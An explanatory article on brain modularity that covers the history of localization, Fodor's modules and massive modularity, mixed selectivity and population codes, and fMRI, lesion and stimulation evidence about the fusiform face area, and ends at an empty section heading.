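# Is the brain modular? Mixed selectivity, distributed coding and the assumptions of AI interpretability

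## What it means to call the brain modular

A module is a part of a system that does a particular job largely on its own. In psychology and neuroscience, modularity is the idea that the mind or brain consists at least in part of modules, such as one that recognizes faces and another that parses sentences. The opposing view is that every mental task draws on large parts of the brain, and that the same tissue contributes to many different tasks.

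The question is hard to settle partly because "modular" means different things in different fields. The entry on modularity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes several senses within the study of the mind alone. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is a mechanism that processes a restricted kind of information. On one reading of the linguist Noam Chomsky, it is an innate body of knowledge, such as knowledge of grammar. For evolutionary psychologists, it is a mental system that natural selection shaped for a specific function. Neuroscientists use the word in other senses, including for a cluster of brain areas with dense connections to one another. A person can therefore consistently accept that the brain has modules in one sense and deny it in another.

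### A short history of localization

Philosophers from Aristotle onwards divided the mind into faculties such as perception, memory and judgment, and supposed that the same faculty of judgment deals with mathematics, politics and music. Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided it by subject matter, giving music and mathematics a faculty each, and assigned every faculty its own organ in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* counts 27 faculties on his list, including wit and love of offspring. Gall believed that he could read them from bumps on the skull. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested the idea by cutting out pieces of animals' brains. Small cuts in different places produced no specific mental losses, so he concluded that mental functions are diffuse throughout the cerebrum, but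 according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* his instruments were too crude for precise lesions. Localization, the assignment of functions to places, revived in 1861, when the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient nicknamed Tan, who could utter only that syllable, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Tan's damage was extensive and his epilepsy lifelong, according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, which also lists several earlier claims to the same discovery. Carl Wernicke then explained language as the joint product of several simpler processes in different places, effectively ending the search for a seat of each higher faculty, according to *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*. In the twentieth century electrodes allowed researchers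 to record single neurons, and between the 1950s and 2013 the number they could record at once doubled about every seven years, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*.

### Four scales

Gall, Broca and modern physiologists who use electrodes have studied things of very different sizes. The claim that the brain is modular can be true or false at each of four scales.

At the scale of mental systems, the question is whether the mind has specialized parts, such as a system that handles faces and little else, whatever tissue carries them out. Fodor's criteria for a module belong at this scale. The chief one is that a module cannot draw on the rest of what a person knows. A mental system need not have its own place in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) calls a system "strongly localized" only if its circuitry is both fairly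 circumscribed and dedicated to that system alone, since one circuit may serve several functions.

At the scale of regions and networks, modularity means that a patch of cortex, or a set of connected patches, deals with one kind of mental process far more than with others.

Any such patch contains millions of neurons, and whether it is modular at this smaller scale depends on their selectivity. A neuron is selective for something when its firing rate depends on it. For example, it may fire faster for faces than for houses, or for leftward than for rightward motion. One common index of selectivity, d′, is the difference between a neuron's mean responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) of its responses. Some neurons are selective for only one variable, while others have mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on several. At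 the scale of neuron groups, a region is modular if its cells fall into distinct classes with different response profiles, but not if every cell has its own blend and the blends shade into one another.

Directions in population activity take more explaining. Suppose that a researcher records *N* neurons and writes down their firing rates at one moment, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. These *N* numbers fix a point in a space with *N* dimensions. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each neuron, and the activity along it is the weighted sum

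*y* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

A group of neurons can represent two variables separately even when every neuron responds to both. Suppose one neuron fires, relative to its resting rate, in proportion to *m* + *c*, and another in proportion to *m* − *c*, where *m* is the motion of a stimulus and *c* is its colour. Both neurons are mixed, and an observer who records only one of them cannot tell a change of motion from a change of colour. But the two signals add up to 2*m* and differ by 2*c*, so a downstream cell that adds them receives motion alone, and one that subtracts them receives colour alone. This is a simple population code, in which the joint activity of the neurons carries information that cannot be read from any one of them. The directions for motion and colour in this joint activity are at right angles. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026),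 a review of recordings from many tasks, concludes that separable directions can also coexist with a continuum of mixed neurons in real brains.

### How researchers gather the evidence

The oldest method is to study people with brain damage. Some patients with prosopagnosia, or face-blindness, can no longer identify faces but still recognize other objects. That alone does not establish a separate system for faces. Faces all share one layout and may be harder to tell apart than other objects, so mild damage to a general system would affect face recognition first. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* counters this explanation with a patient known as CK, who had great trouble recognizing everyday objects but could still identify faces. Together, the two patterns form a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one function and spares a second,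 while damage to another part does the reverse. This evidence depends on how well each function is tested, and *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) addresses the criticism that tests of the "spared" function have often been too easy.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can scan the whole brain of a healthy person. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel of about one cubic millimetre contains one to two million neurons and other cells, according to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. Many studies have used voxels three millimetres on a side, which have 27 times that volume. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis* notes that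 voxels are wider than the columns of neurons in the primary visual cortex that prefer lines of the same tilt, which are about half a millimetre wide. Many neighbouring neurons must share a preference before a scan can detect it. A songbird study, *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, therefore warns against inferring the selectivity of single cells from fMRI.

A fine electrode in the brain records electrical spikes from the few neurons around its tip and times each spike to the millisecond. Software then sorts the spikes by shape into "units", which may be single neurons or small clusters of neurons that the software cannot separate. In humans, these recordings come from patients, usually with epilepsy, whose surgeons have implanted electrodes for medical reasons. Newer probes have many recording sites. The version of the Neuropixels probe in *Large-scale high-density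 brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* has 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shank and can record from 384 of them at a time.

Estimates of how "pure" a brain region is depend on how its neurons were sampled. Earlier single-electrode studies of macaque face patches, regions of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces in fMRI, found that 90 percent or more of the neurons were face-selective. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, used Neuropixels probes in two such patches and found that only 54.5 and 51.6 percent of the visually responsive cells reached a d′ of 0.2, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They think the probes probably pick up many small, poorly isolated or weakly driven cells, and that parts of the probes often lay outside the patch.

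Recordings and scans show what brain activity correlates with, and researchers interfere with that activity to find out what it contributes. They silence tissue with cold or drugs, or use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. In patients, they can pass a small current through an implanted electrode. De Sousa, in *Are specific areas in the brain responsible for specific thoughts and behavior?*, describes a man who received such stimulation in a face-selective region. He saw a researcher's face turn into a cartoon, and when he looked at a box or a ball, he saw a face on top of it.

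Decoding is a way to analyse data from voxels or neurons. A researcher trains a simple classifier to guess from brain activity what a person or animal was seeing, then tests it on trials left out of the training. Success above chance means that the activity contains information about what was seen. Most decoders are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold. A downstream neuron might do roughly the same, but successful decoding doesn't show that any neuron does. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues used fMRI patterns in this way to show that a face region also carries information about other objects. Nancy Kanwisher, who had described the region as a face module, replied that the brain might not use that information.

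### Recognizing a face

Few everyday abilities have been studied more at all four scales than face recognition. Selective losses in patients suggest that the mind has a system for faces, but the evidence from people who have been face-blind all their lives is less clear. *Progress in perceptual research* discusses a review of 238 such cases, most of which also showed signs of trouble with objects. Gerlach and Starrfelt had found both impairments in ten such people, but their *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (2024) found in a new group of 21 that face recognition can be impaired while object recognition is not.

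Even if a mental system for faces exists, it might run on scattered brain tissue that also does other work. The case for a face region therefore needs its own evidence, and fMRI provides a good deal of it. In the 1990s, Kanwisher and colleagues scanned a dozen people and found a patch on the underside of the right temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, that was far more active for faces than for objects.

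A brain region can be face-selective as a whole even when many of its cells are not. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* (Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from 78 units in five patients with epilepsy, who viewed 60 pictures of faces and places. Both fMRI and electrical recordings had marked the sites as face-selective. Of the 43 units that responded, 19 responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both. The responses to places were as strong as those to faces, and the tissue looked like a face region in a scan because more units responded to faces (36) than to places (24). The sample is small and the electrodes did not always sit at the peak of the face response, so purer clusters may exist nearby.

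The same recordings contain a population code. Eleven of the 36 face-responsive units fired differently to famous and unknown faces. Some fired more to famous faces and others more to unknown ones, and the whole set showed no overall preference. A linear decoder that weighted each unit separately still correctly classified faces as famous or unknown on 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

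Cells that clearly prefer faces may or may not use a code specific to faces. Shi and colleagues described every picture by 60 numerical features and worked out which combination of features drove each face-selective macaque cell. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, each cell responded to much the same combination as it did for other objects. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the combinations changed across the whole population. In one face patch, 62 percent of the cells reversed their preference along the two main dimensions, and the population became newly sensitive to details that distinguish one face from another. Objects did not trigger this change. The weights that reconstructed a face from the late activity failed completely on the early activity, and vice versa. The same neurons therefore used a general object code and then a face code within a fraction of a second,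 which counting face cells could not have revealed.

### The prefrontal and parietal cortex

Faces are a favourable case for specialization because they form a natural category and the cells that respond to them lie close together. Much of the evidence against specialization comes from the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex, which are further removed from sensory input. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. The parietal cortex lies towards the top and back of the head, between the frontal lobes and the visual areas.

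Bayones and colleagues note that in many sensory areas, a plot of one neuron's firing against one stimulus feature is still among the clearest descriptions available. In prefrontal and parietal areas, single neurons often respond to several things at once and change their behaviour during a trial. Researchers study these areas for working memory (holding something in mind for a few seconds) and for decisions, including those where the rule changes from one moment to the next. In one common experiment, a monkey feels a vibration on the fingertip, waits, feels another and reports how the two compare. In the studies that Bayones and colleagues review, the prefrontal population preserved the frequency of the first vibration throughout the wait, even though the firing pattern that carried it kept changing. It can also be hard to assign a single function to a whole region. The temporo-parietal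 junction, at the lower edge of the parietal lobe, becomes active when people think about what others believe, and De Sousa points out that it also has a key role in attention.

### Four positions

The first of the four positions in the current debate concerns modules of the mind. Fodor held that perception and language depend on modules but reasoning does not. Defenders of massive modularity extend the thesis to the whole mind, using a looser notion of a module. The second position is that the cortex has specialized regions and networks, which respond far more to one kind of mental process than to others and are necessary for that process. Proponents of the third start from mixed selectivity and look for order in the joint activity of neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, where attempts to classify neurons one by one have often failed. The fourth and most sweeping position is that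 the brain has no privileged areas, that mental functions belong to large, changing networks across it, and that a cortical area is the wrong unit of analysis.

Some of these four positions are compatible because they concern different scales. A neuroscientist can believe that a brain region specializes in faces and also that its neurons have mixed selectivity, since the first belief is about the region and the second is about the cells inside it. Two positions conflict directly when they concern the same scale, as when one researcher assigns a function to a cortical area and another denies that areas have functions of their own.

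## Fodor's modules and the claim that the whole mind is modular

Most later argument about modules as mental systems goes back to Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor divided the mind into input systems and central systems. Input systems turn signals from the senses into hypotheses about the world, for example that there is a chair by the window or that somebody has spoken a particular sentence. Central systems use these hypotheses to form beliefs, solve problems and make decisions. He argued that only input systems are modular. Defenders of massive modularity believe that central systems are modular too. They include evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection.

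The two camps mean different things by "module". A Fodorian module is fast, automatic and closed to the rest of a person's knowledge. A functional module is any mental system specialized for a particular job, even if it is slow, deliberate and open to other knowledge.

### Nine marks of a module

Fodor gave nine marks of a module. The examples below are his own or standard ones from the later literature.

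| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow range of inputs | Colours, faces or the grammar of sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input arrives | English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The person cannot inspect its intermediate steps | A listener is aware of what a sentence means, not of how the meaning was reached |
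| Speed | It finishes within about half a second | People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about a quarter of a second |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind | Visual illusions persist after the viewer learns the truth |
| Shallow outputs | It delivers everyday categories, not theoretical ones | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits | Area V4, for colour |
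| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare other systems | Some patients lose only the ability to see motion |
| Characteristic development | It matures in a set order and at a set pace | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

To count as modular, a system needs only most of these marks, to an appreciable degree, and some marks matter more than others. Fodor called informational encapsulation the essence of modularity. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* distinguishes a system's inputs, which it processes, from its database, which is the stored information it can consult while doing so. A system for recognizing words, for example, has speech sounds as its inputs and a mental dictionary as its database. Domain specificity limits the inputs, while encapsulation limits the database, so a system with no encapsulation could consult everything the person knows.

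The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines are equally long, but the one with arrowheads pointing inward at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads pointing outward. The lines still look unequal after a viewer measures them and comes to believe they are equal. Fodor explains this by saying that the visual system's database does not include the viewer's beliefs about the drawing.

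Another drawing, by the cognitive scientist Roger Shepard, better illustrates what the database does include. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) use it in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* to explain Fodor's point. Two identical monsters stand in a corridor drawn in perspective, and the one that seems further away looks much bigger. Outside drawings, a distant object that fills as much of the retina as a near one must be larger, and visual processing relies on this rule. A viewer can read this explanation and still see a big monster chasing a small one.

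Encapsulation helps explain some of the other marks. A process with a small database can search it faster, and a process that does not depend on a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fodor also thought encapsulation had an obvious biological benefit, because animals that saw what they hoped or expected to see, rather than what was there, would soon die out.

Researchers still disagree about whether perception is encapsulated. When people watch a film of somebody saying "ga" with the sound "ba" dubbed over it, they hear "da". The philosopher Jesse Prinz took such effects as evidence against encapsulation, but a single speech system might take both sights and sounds as inputs. That explanation is harder to apply when two beeps make one flash look like two, because no single specialized system obviously handles both flashes and beeps. The meaning of a sentence also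 appears to affect what people hear, which is a further problem for encapsulation. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence ends with "axle" and "peel" when it ends with "orange".

It would be a bigger problem for Fodor's view if beliefs and desires changed what people see, but much of the evidence that they do has another explanation. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be further away than people who had thrown a light one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study in which participants were told to report only how far away the target looked. The effort had probably changed people's judgment rather than their vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this that the evidence against encapsulated perception is weaker than critics suppose.

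The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures. In a 1966 study, Western adults were more susceptible than most other groups, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. The visual system's database therefore seems to depend partly on what people see while growing up. This is evidence against a wholly innate visual system, but not against encapsulation, because adults who see the illusion still see it after learning that the lines are equal in length.

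### Why Fodor excluded thinking

Fodor argued that forming a belief is different because nobody can tell in advance which other beliefs will be relevant. In Sperber's example, someone wakes, sees that the street is wet and concludes that it has been raining. But if the street is washed on the first day of every month, and today is the first, the conclusion no longer follows. A fact about street cleaning is therefore relevant to a question about the weather. Fodor called belief formation "isotropic" because any belief may in principle be relevant to any other. He also called it "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for a belief depends partly on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

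Fodor argues that a system that forms beliefs in this way needs access to everything the person knows, which an encapsulated system lacks by definition. If modules must be encapsulated, the central systems that form beliefs are not modules.

Fodor took scientific reasoning as his model of thought, remarking that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy". Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, objects that science is a poor guide to ordinary thinking, since it is a social enterprise and scientists depend on a great deal of outside support. But Fodor's argument only requires ordinary thought to draw on knowledge from unpredictable places, as the wet street example illustrates. A better way to defend modules in central thought is to deny that modules must be encapsulated, as Carruthers and others went on to do.

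Fodor was pessimistic about explaining systems in which everything bears on everything else. He argued that researchers can isolate a module and expect it to behave much as it does in place, but cannot do the same with such a system. He proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

### Arguments for massive modularity

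Defenders of massive modularity think Fodor was wrong to limit modules to perception and language. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers, which natural selection shaped to solve problems that hunter-gatherers faced. Sperber believes modules come in all sizes, down to some that deal with a single concept. Carruthers's more cautious, "moderately massive" version includes a non-modular arena for conscious belief and decision, but he thinks the language module creates this arena by combining the outputs of other modules.

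One argument that the whole mind is modular is that natural selection can improve one part of an organism without spoiling the others only if the parts can vary separately. The mind is complex and evolved, so it probably has separable parts. The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie reply that many traits do not vary separately. For example, the number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental processes that make its body symmetrical, and growth also seems to link the sizes of different brain areas. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, adds that a separable part need not be a module in any sense that Fodor would recognize, because separability implies nothing about what information the part can use. The argument works better for functional modules, but that conclusion is much weaker.

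Cosmides and Tooby argue that specialized mechanisms are more efficient because "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Rules for choosing food are of little use for choosing a mate, and a single method for both would do each job worse than a specialized one. Natural selection should therefore have favoured many specialists. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that this overlooks another design, in which a general reasoning system draws on a library of specialized knowledge about food, mates and other subjects. Such a mind would have expertise in many fields without a separate processor for each, so we can't infer which design people have from the fact that they are good at a task.

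It is also unclear what counts as one task. Choosing a mate might be one problem or fifty, depending on how finely a theorist divides it. Pietraszewski and Wertz reply that functions exist at many levels of detail. It is equally correct to say that the gut digests food, that the small intestine absorbs nutrients, and that tiny projections in its lining capture particular kinds of nutrient. This is a fair answer, but the number of modules then depends on the level of description, which makes the figure of "hundreds or thousands" hard to interpret.

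The third argument is that if thinking is a kind of computing, it must finish in reasonable time with the resources a brain has. A person with only 100 beliefs would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations of them to consider. At a billion a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Carruthers and others conclude that mental processes must be encapsulated, so that each has little information to search, and that the mind therefore consists of modules.

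Samuels accepts that thinking must avoid exhaustive searches but denies that encapsulation is the only way to do so. A system may have access to a whole database but look at only a few items each time. Carruthers replies that central systems need only "wide-scope" encapsulation. A system encapsulated in this sense can use some outside information but not all of it at once, because it has shortcuts for searching and rules for when to stop. Fodor required "narrow-scope" encapsulation, which means that a system can use no information from outside itself.

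This makes Carruthers's premise more plausible, but his conclusion no longer follows from it. Samuels's general reasoner can access the whole library, but it also looks at only a small part of its knowledge at a time, so it would be encapsulated in the wide sense without being divided into modules. Minds must search selectively for their computations to be tractable, but they could do this whether or not they are massively modular.

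### Catching cheaters

General arguments of this kind cannot establish which specialized systems exist. The best-known attempt to find one began with a reasoning puzzle, the Wason selection task. Participants see cards and a rule, such as "if a card has an X on one side, it has a 5 on the other", and must say which cards they would turn over to check whether the rule has been broken. Cosmides found that people's choices depend on what the rule is about. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, describe a version in which the rule is that an employee who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People choose different cards depending on whose role they imagine themselves in. Those who imagine themselves as workers tend to look for employers who withhold a pension that someone has earned, while those who imagine themselves as employers tend to look for employees with pensions they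 did not earn.

Cosmides attributed such results to a module for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. A broader system that notices when anyone breaks a rule about what people may or must do could also explain them. Cheating is one way to break such a rule, so many experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Villena describes later versions that reverse the social contract to test them separately. Evidence from patients is not decisive either, because according to Prinz, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties. The experiments are good evidence that content affects reasoning, but weaker evidence for a system as narrow as the one Cosmides proposed.

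People who do well on one kind of demanding mental task tend to do well on others. A general mechanism could explain this, but so could modules that share parts, which Carruthers allows, because a person with one good shared part would do better on many tasks.

### Fodor's second attack

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that a wholly modular mind could not deliver information to the right module. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something must first sort the shapes. That sorter must handle both kinds, so it is less specialized than either module. If the sorter has its own specialized parts, they need a sorter too, and so on.

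Clark Barrett replies that specialized devices can select their own inputs. Many enzymes work in the same pool of molecules, and each binds only to those that fit it, so nothing has to route molecules to the right enzyme. Mental systems might likewise post their results in a shared workspace, where each module responds only to what matches its template. This removes the logical difficulty but leaves open whether the mind has such a workspace.

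Fodor's other objection was that computation is local. A computer program works on the form of the symbols it is processing, whereas good thinking depends on context that may be anywhere in memory. Fodor called the combination of computation, innate knowledge and massive modularity the only remotely plausible theory of the mind available, but argued that it was false. Sperber answers that context can affect a whole system without any single module having access to all of it, because many modules may be ready to run but compete for limited resources. For example, a wet street and the date can together make the memory of street cleaning more salient. The module that uses this memory then gets the resources, and the usual inference that it has rained is never made. Sperber admits that this proposal is vague, but Fodor needed to rule it out for his argument to work and had not done so.

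Some of their disagreement is harder to see as a dispute about the mind. Both discuss a device that applies one rule of logic: given "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*, conclude *q*. Fodor, Sperber, and Barrett and Kurzban all agree about what the device does, but they classify it differently. Fodor denied that it was encapsulated, because it works on any subject. Sperber calls it a perfect example of a module, because it ignores everything else the person knows, including any evidence that *q* is false. Barrett and Kurzban even consider it domain-specific, because it accepts only statements of the right form.

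### From encapsulation to specialized function

Barrett and Kurzban proposed in 2006 that specialization of function should define a module, and that encapsulation is at most a feature of some modules. They note that livers, eyes and hair follicles are all specialized, yet nobody expects them to meet a single list of criteria. They also argue that a system that makes decisions will often need information from many sources, so natural selection had no reason to cut it off from them.

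They also think that encapsulation is always relative to a kind of information. In experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, even though they knew it was fudge. The system that produces disgust apparently does not respond to that knowledge, though it may respond to many other kinds of information. On this view, the useful question about any mental system is which inputs affect it and how, rather than whether it counts as a module.

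Fodor thought that this made the word uninteresting. Almost every cognitive scientist draws diagrams of the mind with boxes for different processes, and if each box is a module, then everybody believes in massive modularity. In 2005 he complained that confusing modules with functional parts had embarrassed the field for decades. Sperber's remedy is to require a module to be a distinct adaptation with its own evolutionary history, which is a stronger claim than a box in a diagram and can be false. Barrett and Kurzban think that the claim gains content when a researcher specifies a function and predicts which inputs will matter. By 2006, Carruthers had moved far from Fodor's concept. He began with five of Fodor's nine marks and then dropped three of them, keeping the requirements that damage can affect a module separately and that other systems cannot inspect its workings.

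Villena suggests treating massive modularity as a method for finding hypotheses. A researcher picks a problem that human ancestors faced, imagines a mechanism that would have solved it and derives a surprising prediction. For example, the hypothesis that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment predicts that people will be less angry at someone who gained a great deal by harming them, and experiments have confirmed this. As Villena says, this result supports the hypothesis about anger but not the claim that the whole mind is modular. Villena's view of the thesis as a method seems a sensible description of what it has contributed so far.

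### Do the two sides disagree at all?

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the whole debate rests on a mistake about levels of analysis. At the intentional level, people describe the mind in terms of a self that has beliefs, pays attention and makes choices. At the functional level there is no such self, only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. At the implementational level there are cells and chemicals. Descriptions at different levels are compatible, just as a description of how vanilla tastes is compatible with a description of the vanillin molecule's structure.

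On Pietraszewski and Wertz's reading, Fodor worked at the intentional level, where modules are the parts of the mind that "you" do not control and central systems are "you". Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where no part is a self with access to all the information. Every mechanism at that level has limited inputs, so it makes no sense to call only some of them encapsulated. Critics who missed this difference took massive modularity to mean a mind full of isolated reflexes. They demanded evidence that proposed modules were automatic, or shared no processes with each other, although the theory implied neither. Pietraszewski and Wertz advise evolutionary psychologists to stop using the word "modularity".

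The diagnosis explains much of the confusion, especially the habit of treating deliberate thought as outside evolution, but it does not settle the debate. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that most defenders of massive modularity claim that modules are domain-specific as well as functionally specialized, and that several of their opponents dispute domain specificity rather than encapsulation. Whether we reason about people and objects with the same mechanism is then a real question at the functional level. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, defend the notion of domain specificity against critics who would abandon it too. Fodor's question can also be asked at the functional level. Pietraszewski and Wertz allow that encapsulation could be described functionally, as the absence of certain inputs, so we can still ask whether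 beliefs are among the inputs to vision.

Philip Robbins and Zoe Drayson set out this exchange in their July 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry without taking a side. They are sceptical of massive modularity itself, finding compelling general arguments for it "hard to come by" and little evidence from brain-damaged patients for modules in high-level thought. They think Fodor's original argument shows that central systems are not modules in his sense, though these systems could be modular in some other way.

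### What either thesis predicts about neurons

Thomas and Brady (2020) describe how the idea of modularity changed over the decades from a principle of good design to a concept based on data about how the brain works. The philosophical theses make few claims about single cells that such data could confirm or refute.

Fodor expected each input system to have its own fixed brain circuits, since hard-wired connections are one way to restrict the flow of information. He expected central systems to have little distinct neural structure, because every process in them can reach all the available information, and so he was pessimistic about a neuropsychology of thought. These predictions concern circuits and regions, not the responses of single neurons. Encapsulation limits which information can influence a process, and the number of variables that drive one neuron doesn't show whether that limit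 exists. A dedicated visual circuit could consist of neurons that each respond to several visual features, and a neuron that fires only for faces could belong to a system that can use everything the person knows.

Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex only loosely resembles the open, undivided system that Fodor had in mind. A cell that responds to a colour, a direction of motion and the current rule combines three variables from one task. It does not follow that the cell, or the area around it, has access to all of a person's beliefs.

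Functional modules are even less tied to particular places in the brain. Barrett and Kurzban explicitly take no position on how the brain implements them. They compare the brain to a stereo, in which each wire has a function but wires with different functions cross, so cutting out a three-inch cube would not remove exactly one function. A module may be spread across the brain, and one region may contain neurons from several modules. Different modules may even share neurons, since two specialized systems could each use the signals it needs from cells with mixed selectivity, such as the motion-and-colour pair described earlier. So findings that regions such as the fusiform face area also respond to things other than faces, or that the brain reuses one circuit for many tasks, are evidence against modules with their own locations but not directly against functional modules.

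This tolerance makes functional modularity difficult to test with brain data, because failing to find separate systems is weak evidence against them. If two tasks activate different areas, that is some reason to think they depend on different systems, but if they activate the same area, the systems may still differ in ways too fine for the scanner to detect. Similarly, a double dissociation after brain damage is good evidence for two systems, but its absence shows little, since a lesion seldom follows the boundaries of a module. Barrett and Kurzban compare such damage to taking a hammer to a computer's motherboard, which is modular by design but would still not fail one function at a time.

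A module can also develop in an unexpected part of the brain. In blind people, parts of the cortex that normally receive visual input can process the touch signals used in reading. Critics cited this flexibility as evidence against modules. Barrett and Kurzban answer that what develops there still has a quite specific function, and only its location has changed. To count against a functional module, an experiment would have to show that the supposed specialist does other jobs equally well, or that it is unaffected by the inputs its function requires. To count against a Fodorian module for vision, an experiment would have to show that a belief changed the visual processing itself, not just where the person looked or what they reported afterwards.

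## The case for specialized regions and networks

Many neuroscientists believe that some mental functions have their own brain regions, although a functional module does not need one. A region is specialized if one kind of mental process engages and needs it far more than other kinds do. The specialization may be innate or learned, and the region may use anything the person knows.

Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, argues that "at least a few" brain regions are highly specialized for high-level functions. Her test is whether a region responds more to one task than to any other, and she treats the answer as a matter of degree. Many brain-imaging papers show only that a task activates one region more than other regions, which leaves open what else activates that region. Her main examples are regions that respond to faces, places and bodies. The neuroscientist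 Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues make a similar claim about language, but for a network of areas rather than a single region.

### The fusiform face area

A whole-brain scan compares so many voxels that some will differ between two conditions by chance, and even a real difference between two sets of pictures can have several explanations. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, dealt with both problems by working in two stages. They first ran what researchers now call a localizer, scanning people as they looked at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, part of the fusiform gyrus, the ridge of cortex that gives the area its name, was significantly more active for faces. They then fixed the boundaries of this area in each person and measured its response to new pictures.

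The new pictures tested rival explanations. In five people, the area responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions of them, and more to photographs of faces than of houses. It might still have been responding to anything human or alive, so another five people saw faces with the hair hidden and human hands. Faces again produced the stronger response, even when people had to match consecutive pictures, a task that demands attention and fine distinctions for both hands and faces.

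By 2010, dozens of studies had measured the area's response to other pictures and tasks. Kanwisher reports that in studies with fairly high resolution, no other object has produced more than half the response that faces do. She says researchers must measure this ratio on different data from those they used to find the area, because chance fluctuations would otherwise inflate it. The area's activity also varies from trial to trial with people's success at detecting and identifying faces, and it rises when they imagine a face with their eyes closed. Kanwisher thinks later experiments have ruled out an older rival theory that the area handles fine distinctions within any category in which a person is an expert, such as birds for a birdwatcher.

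A twofold difference is large for fMRI, but the area still responds to objects. Researchers usually measure a response as the percentage by which the signal rises above its level while a person looks at a plain cross, so a twofold difference might be a rise of 2 percent for faces and 1 percent for objects.

### Damage and electrical stimulation

Damage in roughly the same place as the fusiform face area can selectively impair face perception, which is evidence that something there is necessary for recognizing faces. Electrical stimulation is more precise than a lesion, and it can change how a face looks. When a mild current reached two sites half an inch apart in his fusiform gyrus, a patient named Ron Blackwell told a researcher, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed" (Medical Xpress, 2012).

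*Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception* (Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) reports several controls for the experiment with Blackwell. Stimulation did not change how objects looked to him, and faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate or stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes that were not face-selective. Stimulating the face-selective region distorted how faces looked but did not significantly impair his ability to name famous faces on a screen.

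Stimulating most face-selective sites does not produce such effects. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020), Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues stimulated 52 fusiform sites in patients who were looking at a face. The patients reported distortions at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance with so few sites. The location of the nine effective sites is more informative, because all of them lay in the posterior fusiform gyrus. The three that were not face-selective were right next to sites that were, so the current probably spread to those. In one patient, stimulation distorted the face at a posterior site but had no such effect at two other face-selective sites a centimetre away. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues call these reports anecdotal, because the clinical setting left little room for controls. The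 results support a causal role for part of the face-selective cortex, but a strong response to faces does not guarantee that a site has this role.

### Attempts to refute face selectivity

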